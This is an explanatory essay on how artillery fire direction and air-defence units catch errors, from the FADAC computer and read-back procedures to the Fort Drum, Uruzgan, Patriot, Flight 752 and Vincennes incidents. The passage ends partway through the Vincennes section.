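The M18 gun direction computer, which soldiers called FADAC, took over the calculation. An operator entered the target, the weather and the details of the guns, and the machine computed the charge, deflection, fuze setting and elevation. It simulated the shell's trajectory and could use more exact data than a team working with charts and slide rules. The Department of the Army's *Operation of the Gun Direction Computer M18, Cannon Gunnery Application* (1970) describes it as the primary means of producing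 firing data but requires a manual system to supplement it, normally in the same fire direction centre.

The manual team of chart operators and human computers was there mainly to finish a mission by hand if the computer or its generator failed, so FADAC did not immediately abolish their jobs. Sustained operation also required four people to run the equipment, two for the computer and two for the generator, although members of the centre normally looked after the generator as an extra duty.

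When both teams worked on a mission, comparing their answers could also expose either team's mistakes. The answers were not expected to match exactly, because the manual method used approximations. A centre that compared them had to decide how large a difference to stop for. If it allowed 10 mils, for example, an error of 6 mils would pass.

FADAC's own checks mostly tested whether the machine was working. One light blinked when data became corrupted in a transfer inside the machine, and another blinked when an operator entered a number too large for it. Neither check could catch a grid reference that was wrong but plausible. The display normally showed an entry as the operator typed it and erased it when the operator pressed the enter key, so a supervisor who looked a moment later had to recall it to the display to check it. The Army told supervisors to make sure that operators entered correct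 data and did not use obsolete data.

When an observer asked for a small correction, FADAC could save time by adjusting its previous answer instead of simulating the whole trajectory again. As a safeguard, it automatically ran the full computation if a single correction exceeded 400 metres in range or to the side, or 50 metres in height. It did not do this when several smaller corrections added up to more than the limit, so an operator who trusted the safeguard without knowing about this gap could make two corrections of 300 metres without triggering the full computation.

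FADAC also took over a check that people had done with maps. The 1970 manual includes a routine for no-fire areas and explains how to use it to protect a moving patrol. Such a routine can compare every target with every listed area without errors from fatigue, but somebody has to enter the patrol's position and keep it up to date.

### Most of the error came from the observer

The Army's Human Engineering Laboratory measured how much of the total error a better fire direction centre could remove. *Human Engineering Laboratory Battalion Artillery Tests (HELBAT)* (Horley, 1972) describes its field tests with howitzer battalions at Fort Hood, Texas. In the first test, the battalions fired surprise missions without ranging shots. Researchers recorded where the shells landed and checked the work of each part of the battalion against a more accurate measurement or an independent control team.

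Forward observers accounted for 53 percent of the total error, because they misjudged their own position, the direction of the target or its distance. The fire direction centre accounted for 26 percent, and weather data, survey and the placing of the guns for the other 21 percent. Horley's chart labels these as shares of variance, the square of the typical spread. If that is correct, eliminating the fire direction centre's errors would have reduced the typical spread by only about 14 percent, since √0.74 is about 0.86, while eliminating the observers' errors would have reduced it by about 31 percent.

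The researchers had set up an independent control centre that received the same information as the battalion's own centre and computed the same missions. They dropped it for the second test, in which FADAC computed all the missions, but they still recorded communications and compared the battalion's results with a computer solution. Horley gives no new figure for the fire direction centre's share, so we can't tell from the tests how much FADAC reduced the centre's errors.

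The observers' errors remained large. In the second test, observers using a map, a compass and an estimated distance misplaced the target by an average of 400 metres. Two teams working from such a report could compute the elevation to the nearest mil and still send the shells 400 metres from the target. When observers used a laser rangefinder to find their own position as well as the target's direction and distance, the average error fell to 24 metres.

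The laser method included a check on the input. The observer measured the distance to two landmarks and the angle between them. The fire direction centre used the distances to plot the observer's position, calculated the angle from there, and compared it with the observer's measurement. A wrong distance or a misidentified landmark would usually make the two angles disagree. This is more useful than repeating the arithmetic, because the angle is measured independently of the distances. The check can't detect a misidentified target, such as a farm lorry mistaken for a military vehicle.

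Observers without such equipment were still a weak point almost two decades later. In *Applying the National Training Center Experience*, Goldsmith, Hodges and Burn (1990) found that only about a third of simulated artillery missions at the Army's main desert training centre were effective or suppressive. They concluded that observers with only a map, compass and binoculars could not consistently put the first full volley on target.

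### TACFIRE and AFATDS

In the late 1960s, the Army awarded Litton Industries the contract for TACFIRE, the Tactical Fire Direction System, which extended automation from calculating firing data to sending messages. An observer could enter a call for fire on a digital device and send it to the fire direction centre's computer, so an operator no longer had to write down the numbers from a voice message. The later Battery Computer System put a computer with each battery. AFATDS, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, succeeded TACFIRE in the 1990s and combined fire planning, coordination and fire direction. Units can set AFATDS to hold missions for human review or let them through without it.

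These systems reduced the need for people to copy down calls for fire, plot targets on charts and look up elevations by hand. This should have made mistakes in those tasks rarer, including swapping digits when copying, using the wrong scale on a chart and using the wrong slide in the firing table. Observers can still mistype a number in a digital message.

How far errors fell is harder to establish. The *Battery Computer System (BCS) Human Factors Field Evaluation*, from tests at Fort Hood in early 1982, used questionnaires in which soldiers from two battalions rated the system on five-point scales. Operators can say whether a keyboard confused them, but they can't reliably report how many wrong targets they entered, because they would have corrected the ones they noticed.

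Digital links also change which errors a second computation can catch. Suppose operators at a battalion and a battery each type the target into their own computer from the observer's radio call. If one of them makes a typing error, the two answers will differ. If the battalion's computer instead sends the target to the battery's, the battery's operator can't mistype it, but both computers will use any error already in the battalion's record, so comparing their answers won't reveal it. The comparison can still reveal a hardware fault or a difference in weather data.

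If both machines run the same program, they share its faults. According to *British Artillery Fire Control*, British developers had written a separate trajectory program by 1988 to help test BATES, the British Army's artillery command system, before it reached the guns. They recognised that faulty software could endanger people on their own side in training as well as in war. Testing against a separate program moves the second computation from each mission to the laboratory. This can catch a wrong formula before thousands of missions use it, but it cannot catch a wrong target in a particular mission.

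### Fort Drum, March 2002

At 7:20 a.m. on 20 March 2002, two 105 mm shells exploded near a mess tent at Fort Drum, New York, where soldiers of the 110th Military Intelligence Battalion were eating breakfast. A howitzer about three miles away had fired the shells during a live-fire exercise. The soldiers were about 200 yards from the edge of the target area, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Training accident kills one soldier, injures 14 others* (2002), an Associated Press story from the next day.

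Private First Class William Hamm died in the accident, Staff Sergeant Eric Hall died in hospital that night, and another 13 soldiers were wounded. AccessWDUN's *Second soldier dies after artillery shell accident near mess tent* adds that the shells landed about a mile and a half short of their target and that a military team was investigating, with a report likely in six to nine months.

Neither story gives a cause or explains how the battery computed its data. They leave open whether someone omitted the target's altitude and a computer silently replaced it with a default value. If the default is too low, the computed aim point is below the ground, and the shell hits the surface short of the target. With an altitude 100 metres too low, a shell descending at 10 degrees lands roughly 600 metres short, and one descending at 20 degrees roughly 300 metres short. A shortfall of a mile and a half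 would require an altitude error of a few hundred metres at those angles, or less on a flatter trajectory. A wrong charge is another possible cause, since mistakes with charges and fuzes in the 1944 tally caused range errors of up to 2,500 yards, or 1.4 miles.

The check that could have stopped the shells depends on which mistake sent them short:

| Possible mistake | Would a second computation reveal it? | What else could catch it? |
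|---|---|---|
| Slip in plotting or calculating | Yes, if someone repeats the work independently | Comparison with an earlier mission nearby |
| Target altitude missing or wrong | Only if the second person finds the altitude separately | A program that refuses to compute without an altitude |
| Wrong target position from the observer | No | A separate measurement of the target |
| Fault in the program | Only if the second method uses a different program or manual tables | Testing before use |
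| Wrong charge loaded at the gun | No, because it happens later | A second soldier checking the charge |

A missing altitude is easier to overlook in software than on paper. A human computer who has no altitude for the target can't work out the site, and has to look the altitude up or ask for it. A program can carry on if its designers gave the field a default value. FADAC had similar defaults for other inputs. Its "set up" button reset all the constants for a given calibre of gun to standard values, and an operator who pressed it and forgot to re-enter the real values would still get an answer.

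A second team computing the firing data by hand can catch the missing altitude if it reads the target's height from a map. If it copies the height from the machine's target record, it will get the same wrong gun elevation as the machine. The map can also be wrong, or the team can read the height at the wrong point. According to British Artillery in World War 2, when British gunners fired without ranging shots, wrong target heights caused larger range errors than wrong map positions. Gunners often had a fairly accurate position from sound ranging or air photographs, but took the height from a map on which a road junction could be 100 metres out of place.

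A minimum elevation for the gun can catch errors from several of these sources without anyone having to find the mistake. The 1939 manual has the chief of each gun section measure and announce the minimum, and the recorder write it down. On a training range, an officer can work out the lowest elevation that will carry a shell with a given charge past the near edge of the target area, and forbid the crew to fire below it. Data that would drop a shell on a mess tent short of that edge should fail this test, whether the cause was a slip, a wrong grid reference or a missing altitude. The limit won't help if the crew loads too weak a charge, since the elevation will still look correct. It may also fail if the officer took the ground height from the same faulty record.

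## Relaying, reading back and overhearing messages

Recomputing the firing data doesn't catch an error that was already in the call for fire when it arrived. On a voice radio, the observer sends the call in three transmissions. The fire direction centre repeats each one before the observer sends the next, according to Honest MOS's *Call for fire*, an unofficial guide to the Army's published procedure. Soldiers and pilots call this a read-back.

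A read-back lets the sender compare what the receiver heard with what the sender meant. If the fire direction centre hears a 5 as a 9, the observer can correct it. But if the observer misread the map, the centre reads back the wrong grid reference exactly as sent, and the observer has no reason to object.

Studies of civil aviation have measured how often controllers catch wrong read-backs. Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control*, studied ten hours of recordings in which controllers gave 1,169 clearances and instructions. Pilots read back nine of them wrongly, and controllers corrected seven of those nine, or 78 percent. With so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 97 percent. In a similar study from 1993, controllers missed 11 percent of the wrong read-backs.

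Many errors start with the sender, and a read-back does little to catch these. Lennertz and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis of incidents in which controllers in the same airspace lost radio contact with an aircraft. In 22 percent of these, the controller had never given the pilot the new frequency, and in 14 percent had given a wrong one. Pilot errors, such as misunderstanding or misdialling the frequency, accounted for 13 percent. Like other incident data, these figures leave out the mishearings that a read-back corrected.

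### When silence meant consent

On some American artillery nets, the observer called the fire direction centre directly while a fire support officer at a higher headquarters listened. The mission went ahead as requested unless the officer spoke up to stop or change it, so this check did not delay missions that nobody objected to.

The officer knew where friendly patrols were and had heard the other observers' calls. The officer could notice that two observers were describing the same enemy column, or that one was asking for fire on the hill where the other was sitting. The officer might also know that a helicopter was about to cross the shells' path, and could hear an observer hesitate over a grid reference. The observer making the call usually knew only what was visible from one position.

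The arrangement's weakness is that silence can also mean the officer didn't hear. In the Kansas City recordings, controllers had to repeat 5.5 percent of their clearances and instructions because the pilot did not answer at once. Under a rule that silence means consent, each of those silences would have counted as agreement. The controllers had called those pilots by name, and an officer who is only listening in could easily miss more.

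George Cass, an Army major, wrote in FA Journal (2021), a magazine for artillery soldiers, about serving as a company fire support officer in an exercise at the National Training Center. Cass monitored several radio nets at once, after a week in which some soldiers had slept two to four hours a night. A listener in those conditions may catch very little, and a log of the missions would not show this, because a call the officer missed looks the same as one the officer approved.

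### A navigation team that caught its own mistakes

In the best-known study of people catching errors by overhearing one another, the cognitive scientist Hutchins observed teams navigating large naval vessels near land. He reported the work in the book *Cognition in the Wild*. *Learning from Error*, by Seifert and Hutchins, describes how these teams dealt with mistakes, using notes and recordings from several ships.

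Bearing takers sight landmarks and report the direction of each as a three-digit number. A plotter then draws a line on the chart for each bearing. Two lines give a position, but the team always uses three, which should cross to form only a small triangle. If one bearing is 10 degrees off and the landmark is two nautical miles away, that line misses the true position by about 640 metres and the triangle is visibly larger. The plotter can then tell that something is wrong, but not which bearing caused it.

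Seifert and Hutchins found "surprisingly high rates of error", but the teams detected and corrected virtually all of the errors themselves. Someone who saw only the finished positions would not have suspected so many. The paper doesn't count the errors or tally who caught them, so it gives no catch rate, but it reports that plotters found many of the wrong bearings and that other team members found many errors by watching and listening to the people around them.

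To catch an error, according to the paper, a person must be able to see or hear it, know roughly what the right answer looks like, and be paying attention. Navigation teams were good at knowing what the right answer looked like because of how sailors advanced. Novices began by taking bearings and later moved on to the jobs that used them, so the person receiving a bearing had usually done the job that produced it and knew how it could go wrong. Seifert and Hutchins think that nobody arranged careers this way to catch errors.

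People doing different jobs also noticed different errors. Bearing takers often acted as "meter readers", reporting three digits without picturing the direction they stood for, so they passed on readings they could have recognised as implausible. The plotter had to turn the digits back into a direction to draw the line, which made the mistake obvious.

In one example, someone asked a novice at noon how far west the ship could go and still be back in harbour at 1600. The ship was already at sea to the west, but the novice marked the distance it could cover in four hours, starting from the harbour. If the ship was 10 miles out and travelling at 10 miles an hour, the mark would be 40 miles from the harbour, and the ship would get back at 1900. It would have to turn round at 25 miles to be back on time. The novice had measured correctly but solved the wrong problem, and a more experienced sailor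 who was watching pointed this out. Repeating or remeasuring the novice's answer would not have exposed the mistake.

Being able to hear everyone helps people catch errors but also distracts them. A heavy workload probably leads to more errors and leaves less attention for noticing them. One ship had an evaluator who only monitored the others, which left one fewer person to share the calculations. The evaluator often found errors later than someone doing the work could have.

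Artillery staffs probably catch a smaller share of their errors than these navigation teams did. A team repeats the same calculation with the coast in view, so a mistake missed once may show up in the next position. A fire mission may happen only once, and the observer's report may be the only information about the target.

### What digital routing changed

According to a U.S. Marine Corps manual on observed fire, observers usually follow the same procedure whether the fire direction centre works manually or with a computer. Using a computer changes more for the people between the observer and the guns. James Nemec and Thomas Caldwell, who trained fire support staff at the National Training Center, write in FA Journal that a digital call for fire passes instantly through a series of AFATDS "intervention points". The software also checks the mission against stored boundaries and restricted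 areas and computes the firing data, and the guns receive the result as a fire order.

At these points, the software holds the missions the unit has set for human review. The others go through the headquarters' computer without anyone having to open them, so an officer who would have overheard the request if it had been made by voice may never know about it.

An early description of AFATDS from ALSSA, an American organisation that writes procedures for use across the armed services, shows how a held mission works. In its scenario, a missile's path crosses an air corridor that another headquarters has entered in the system. The AFATDS operator sees an amber warning and has to "OK" the mission. The system then automatically messages the liaison team that works with the air operations centre, and an operator there approves or denies the request. If the request is approved, the mission goes to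 the firing unit.

The software is probably better than a tired officer with several radios at catching conflicts of this kind, and it brings each one to someone who can resolve it. But someone has to keep the entries up to date, as with FADAC's no-fire areas. The officer on the voice net might have heard a patrol report a new position that nobody had entered yet.

Headquarters can also serve purely as a radio link. In a 2021 issue of FA Journal, Samuel Linn, Nathan Levy and Matthew Eden describe setting up "indirect routing", in which each AFATDS computer retransmits messages to extend the network's range. A soldier who relays a voice message for a distant unit has to listen to it to repeat it, but a computer can forward a message without anyone reading it.

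Having a person review every mission would take time. Cass lists five intermediaries between a platoon's observer and the howitzer crew. Under ideal conditions, Cass allows each of them ten seconds to transmit the data, or 50 seconds in total, and the crew then needs at least another 45 to fire. In the exercise, artillery arrived about 15 minutes after Cass called for it. By then the opposing force had destroyed three vehicles in simulated combat and left a platoon unable to fight. Cass blames poor planning of when to call for fire and doesn't say how much of the delay came from people reviewing the request. Still, a delay like that might well lead a unit to let more missions through without review.

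Units still use voice. Nemec and Caldwell report that units at the training centre had trouble keeping digital links working and immediately went back to voice, especially in intense situations with little time. They treat this as a failure of training and maintenance. Going back to voice also means that read-back and overhearing return when people are busiest and least able to listen. Linn, Levy and Eden's unit worked on its digital links for two years and still did not consider the problem solved. Neither article counts errors, so these observations can't show whether voice or digital requests send more shells to the wrong place.

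Aviation has made a similar change by sending some instructions to pilots as text. Lennertz and colleagues note that text rules out errors in reading back, but a controller can still send the wrong clearance and a pilot can misread the right one. Only the addressed aircraft receives the message, so other pilots can't act on it by mistake, but they also can't overhear it and notice that it conflicts with their own instructions.

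### Errors that relays add or pass on

Intermediate headquarters make mistakes of their own. In FA Journal, Jennifer Melfi, the fire control officer of a division's artillery headquarters, describes one from a 2021 exercise. The headquarters chose which unit and ammunition to use for each target, so it needed to know where the firing platoons were. But it was tracking the battalions' fire direction centres, which were often three or four kilometres away, so it sent some fire orders to units that could not reach the target with the recommended ammunition. The platoons discovered the problem when they tried to compute the firing data. A direct link that supplied the platoons' real positions would have prevented this error.

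A relay can also pass on a wrong message accurately. On 5 December 2001, an American air controller near Kandahar, Afghanistan, was arranging an attack on a Taliban position. The Washington Post reported in March 2002 that the controller had worked out the target's coordinates on a handheld GPS receiver before its battery ran out. After the battery was replaced, the receiver reportedly showed its own position, as it was designed to. The controller didn't realise this and gave those coordinates to a B-52 crew. The bomb killed three American soldiers and at least five of their Afghan allies.

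The crew would not have caught the error by reading the coordinates back, because they would have matched what the controller had said. Repeating them through five relays would not have helped either. Someone had to compare the coordinates with the team's own position, which another soldier on the spot or a staff officer with an up-to-date map could have done. Software can also do this if the request includes the sender's position, and it could hold any request for a bomb within a few hundred metres of the sender.

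*On Your Watch*, an article about automation on ships, discusses a similar failure, the 1995 grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. The ship's GPS receiver had lost its satellite signal and was estimating the position from speed and heading. The officers regularly plotted those positions without noticing that the ship was drifting off course. *On Your Watch* argues that automation creates new ways for errors to arise and delays the chance to detect them. The officers' plots all relied on the same receiver, whereas the teams Hutchins observed measured three separate bearings for each position.

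### Uruzgan, February 2010

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province in Afghanistan. The strike killed up to 23 Afghans and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian. They included students, shopkeepers and families visiting relatives, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*.

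American special forces were operating in a nearby village, and a Predator drone was following the vehicles. Analysts called screeners watched its video from Hurlburt Field in Florida, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, which draws on the investigation file. They reported to the drone's crew at another base in the United States. The crew radioed an air controller working with the ground force, and the controller informed the force's commander. A screener's report therefore went through the crew and the controller before it reached the officer who had to decide.

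Major General Timothy McHale led the Army's investigation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), two children had been spotted near the vehicles, but the drone crew led the ground commander to believe the vehicles contained only armed insurgents.

A transcript of the crew's conversations, which the military later released, shows how the wording changed. The screeners reported children. The pilot wondered aloud why they hadn't said "possible", and then told the controller about "possible children". When the controller later asked whether this meant teenagers or toddlers, the crew answered that they were more like adolescents or teenagers. Together these changes made the warning much weaker, though each may have seemed reasonable to a crew looking at blurred video.

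The crew also interpreted the video in light of intercepted communications, which described insurgents gathering to attack the Americans, and reported the vehicles as reinforcements on their way. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*, McHale wrote that the crew "ignored or downplayed" information suggesting anything else. In this case, a relay who only read the screeners' words aloud would have served the commander better.

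But the screeners who reported the children were intermediaries too, so removing everyone between the camera and the commander would have removed their warning. McHale also blamed the command posts for failing to give the ground commander evidence and analysis showing that the vehicles were not a threat.

After firing the first salvo, the helicopter crews saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women were present, and they stopped. Like the plotter on a ship, they had a different view from the people who had supplied the information, and they understood what they saw.

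Commanders also took nearly 12 hours to report the evidence of civilian casualties up the chain because they were waiting for confirmation. According to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*, the special operations headquarters at first refused to report that civilians had probably died, even though the drone's video showed women and children at the scene.

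### Repeating and interpreting

Repeating a message catches errors made in sending or hearing it, and a working digital link prevents most of those errors. The mistakes that matter most for false targets usually arise before the message is sent. On the ships and in Uruzgan, people noticed such mistakes by comparing the message with something else they knew or could see.

An army can gain from a digital link and still lose a useful check. As an invented example, suppose that the receiver mishears 20 of 1,000 voice requests and another 20 are wrong before anyone sends them. Read-back catches 78 percent of the misheard requests, as in the Kansas City recordings, leaving about 4. An officer listening in catches 5 of the requests that were wrong from the start, leaving 15, so about 19 wrong requests get through. A digital link that nobody monitors eliminates the mishearing but lets through all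 20 requests that were wrong from the start. The total is almost the same, although more of the remaining errors may concern the target itself. If the officer also reads the digital requests and still catches 5, the total falls to 15.

The officer's part is harder to do well. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs to look for misrouted trains. Participants were more accurate at matching pieces of information than at analysing and combining them. If the same is true of targeting staffs, a digital link takes over the matching and leaves people with the analysis, which they do less well. They will need time for that analysis, and information that the sender doesn't have.

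The pairs in the rail experiment were also more accurate when they checked independently than when they worked together. For a chain like the one in Uruzgan, this is a reason to send the screeners' original words straight to the ground commander and have the drone crew add its view separately. The commander could then see that the screeners had reported children and that the crew doubted it.

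## Cross-checking aircraft identity in air defence

In Uruzgan, the air controller had time to ask whether the children near the vehicles were teenagers or toddlers. An air-defence crew may have only a minute. It usually has a symbol on a radar screen instead of video, and perhaps a radio link to a headquarters with more information.

### How a battery classifies a track

A radar repeatedly measures an object's position, and a computer works out its speed, height and course from the changes. It then compares these with what different aircraft and missiles can do. An object falling steeply at several times the speed of sound is probably a ballistic missile. One that descends quickly and heads straight for the battery may be an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions. An aircraft that keeps to a published route at the published height is more likely to be friendly.

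The battery also sends an IFF query. IFF has several modes, including Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the encrypted Mode 4. A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. The aircraft's equipment may have failed, the battery may not have loaded the right codes, or the aircraft may be an airliner, which does not carry Mode 4.

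How much a missing reply should count depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles in the 2003 invasion at about 4,000 to 1. Suppose 1 percent of friendly aircraft fail to answer (this and the next two percentages are invented). There would then be 40 silent friendly aircraft for every enemy missile. If 1 percent of those also fly in a way that fits the computer's description of a missile, 0.4 friendly aircraft per missile meet both tests, and 29 percent of the tracks classified as missiles are friendly. If the designers broaden the description so that 5 percent of the silent aircraft fit it, two friendly aircraft per missile meet both tests, and 67 percent of those tracks are friendly.

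Friendly aircraft are especially likely to fit the description on their way home, because they descend towards a base that the battery may be defending.

### What a second echelon adds

A higher headquarters, or second echelon, has flight schedules and may also have radars that picked up the track much earlier. The earlier history can help distinguish an aircraft returning from a mission, which may have been in view for an hour, from a missile launched a minute ago. A radar elsewhere may also show nothing where interference has created a false track on the battery's radar. But if the headquarters sees only the track that the battery sends, it is checking the same radar data a second time.

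Cross-checking also takes time. Suppose a crew has one minute to decide. It takes 15 seconds to notice and read a track, each voice message takes 10 seconds, and battalion takes 20 seconds to check. Over a direct link, the answer arrives after 55 seconds. If another battery has to relay the messages, each direction takes two messages and the answer arrives after 75 seconds, which is too late. If battalion sees the track at the same moment as the crew and doesn't wait to be asked, its "hold" message could reach the crew after 45 seconds.

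The battery's operating mode determines what happens if no answer comes. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, describes the Patriot system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. A headquarters that is slow or out of contact therefore delays the shot in semi-automatic mode but lets it go ahead in automatic mode.

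A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and the consequences of letting a missile through would have been enormous. Patriot operated lower, among ordinary air traffic. Early studies, in which Hawley took part, found that the mode's rules handled ambiguous tracks poorly, and the Army at first told units not to use it.

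That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to engage Iraqi ballistic missiles too quickly for people to control each step. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home confident in the automatic mode. Hawley warned against this confidence in a 1992 paper. *Patriot Wars*, which he also wrote, explains the 2003 losses in a way that partly vindicates his earlier warning, although the British and American inquiries support much of its explanation.

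### The Tornado, March 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. An RAF board of inquiry examined the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board's findings.

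The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared, heading straight for the battery. An IFF query got no reply. The track met all the criteria, and the crew fired in self-defence, as its rules allowed.

The designers had based Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on the many such missiles available around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent to the base. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The wartime record supports this. According to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), American Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion, nine of them successful against ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed friendly aircraft, including the Tornado, whose crew died in the only engagement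 of a supposed anti-radiation missile.

The board found no firm evidence that the Tornado's IFF had answered any query during the mission. It concluded that the IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, which might not have triggered a cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, but that was too early to find a fault that developed later. The navigator checked at the right times that the switches were set correctly, which couldn't show whether the equipment behind them had power. A British air-defence unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault, but this didn't prove that it had received a reply.

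The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, and the board counted this as a contributory factor. But the codes may not have saved this aircraft. If a power failure had disabled the whole IFF system, the Tornado could not have answered in Mode 1 either. A second mode helps when a code is wrong or one part fails, but not when a fault disables both modes.

The battery lacked its normal link to battalion headquarters because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion only by radio through a nearby battery, which had its own voice and data links. This was a slow way to ask for help, and the crew had no shared air picture. The board also thought the missing link might have made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes.

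According to the Ministry of Defence, the board thought a better understanding of the wider situation would probably have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft without a working IFF. The board listed the missing link as one of eight contributory factors, which it did not rank. It is unclear from the summary whether anyone at battalion was watching the Tornado at that moment. Anyone watching could have seen from the aircraft's earlier track and its place in a returning formation that it was not a missile.

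The crew had about one minute to decide. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats more than Iraqi ones and gave little attention to recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A delay could have exposed the error even without another person, because the same radar would have supplied new data, but waiting could have got the crew killed if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

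The Tornado was returning to base at the published height and speed. The people who wrote that procedure had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries. Another procedure covered aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

### The Navy jet and the order to get ready

After the loss of the Tornado, some Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders what Hawley calls a "second look". That arrangement failed on 2 April 2003, when a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

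In Hawley's account, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The battalion's tactical director, the officer controlling its engagements, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries below were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know which mode they were in or forgot. The interceptor searched near the false track with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

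Here the second echelon could communicate with the batteries, and its order led to the shot. Battalion either had no independent evidence that the missile was real or did not use it in time. An Army board later decided that there had been enough evidence to end the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley regards this judgment as hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

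The sources describe the error differently. Hawley, in Armed Forces Journal, and the Defense Science Board both wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. The distinction affects which check would have helped. If the computer had misclassified a real aircraft, a flight schedule or an IFF reply might have corrected it. If no object was there, an IFF query would have gone unanswered, and another radar would have been more useful.

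The pilot of an American aircraft also mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

### What changed after 2003

The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the invasion, as it had in many exercises. With some 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot fire units, a unit could have observed a friendly aircraft on potentially millions of occasions, so even a very rare failure could kill someone. The two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 flights.

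The board also found that the links between Patriot, Navy ships and airborne radar aircraft were much weaker than people assumed, and that in some cases even the connection to battalion was weak. It wrote that "a Patriot battery on the battlefield can be very much alone". It recommended repairing Mode 4, better sharing of air pictures, safe return corridors and more operator control.

Britain's recommendations addressed the specific ways the Tornado's fault had gone unnoticed. The commander who reviewed the inquiry called for every aircraft to exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and for a cockpit warning that covered every type of failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that the recommendations were being put into practice. An exchange in the air is better than a ground test because it tests the whole system in the conditions in which a battery will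 query it. It also requires a positive answer, whereas the earlier check by the air-defence unit could pass without anyone reporting a result.

In Iraq, the US Air Force immediately barred Patriot units from firing without its permission for each shot, even in self-defence. That protected friendly aircraft, but crews facing a ballistic missile often have too little time to ask, and Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one. By then, Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, and none caused damage or loss of life.

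The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe. According to Armed Forces Journal, it requires an operator to consent to each engagement, as keeping the launchers on standby did, but without the drawbacks of that improvised method. An order to get ready should no longer be enough to fire a missile. Training began to include situations like those of 2003 and taught operators how to question the computer's classification.

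Hawley doubts that this was enough. In 2017, training was still not much longer, and the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes kept happening in tests, especially when events departed from the script. The general who asked for the Army Research Laboratory's review described the job as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by "one minute of panic". An operator who must press a button but doesn't know when to doubt the computer may consent every time.

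### Flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after take-off from Tehran. All 176 people on board died. According to Iran's final accident report, published in March 2021, the air-defence crew had moved its mobile launcher that night and had not properly realigned it with north. The system's bearings were therefore wrong by more than 100 degrees.

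The error made an airliner climbing away from the airport appear to be flying towards Tehran. The crew defending the city expected an American cruise missile, and they could not have corrected the direction from the aircraft's speed and height. Checking the same screen again, however carefully, would have shown the same false direction.

A headquarters with another radar could have noticed that nothing was at the reported position and that an airliner was climbing elsewhere. It could also have known about the flight, because according to the Iranian report, the armed forces required airliners to get the air-defence network's approval before starting their engines that night, and flight 752 had received clearance. Information that could have prevented the attack was therefore available somewhere in the system.

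The operator tried to report the target to the coordination centre, but the message did not get through. Less than a minute after detecting the aircraft, the operator fired without having received an answer, then fired a second missile about half a minute later. According to the report, the procedure was not to fire without approval if communication failed. No answer therefore meant no permission to fire, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, but the operator's equipment evidently did not enforce this rule.

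This account comes from Iran, whose forces fired the missiles, and Canada and Ukraine criticised the Iranian report for leaving out much of what investigators would need to check it. The misaligned launcher and failed message explain how the operator could have made the mistake, but not why Iran kept its civil airspace open while its air defences were expecting an attack.

### USS Vincennes

A working link does not prevent errors if the aircraft identity sent over it is wrong. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The ship shot down the airliner about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board.

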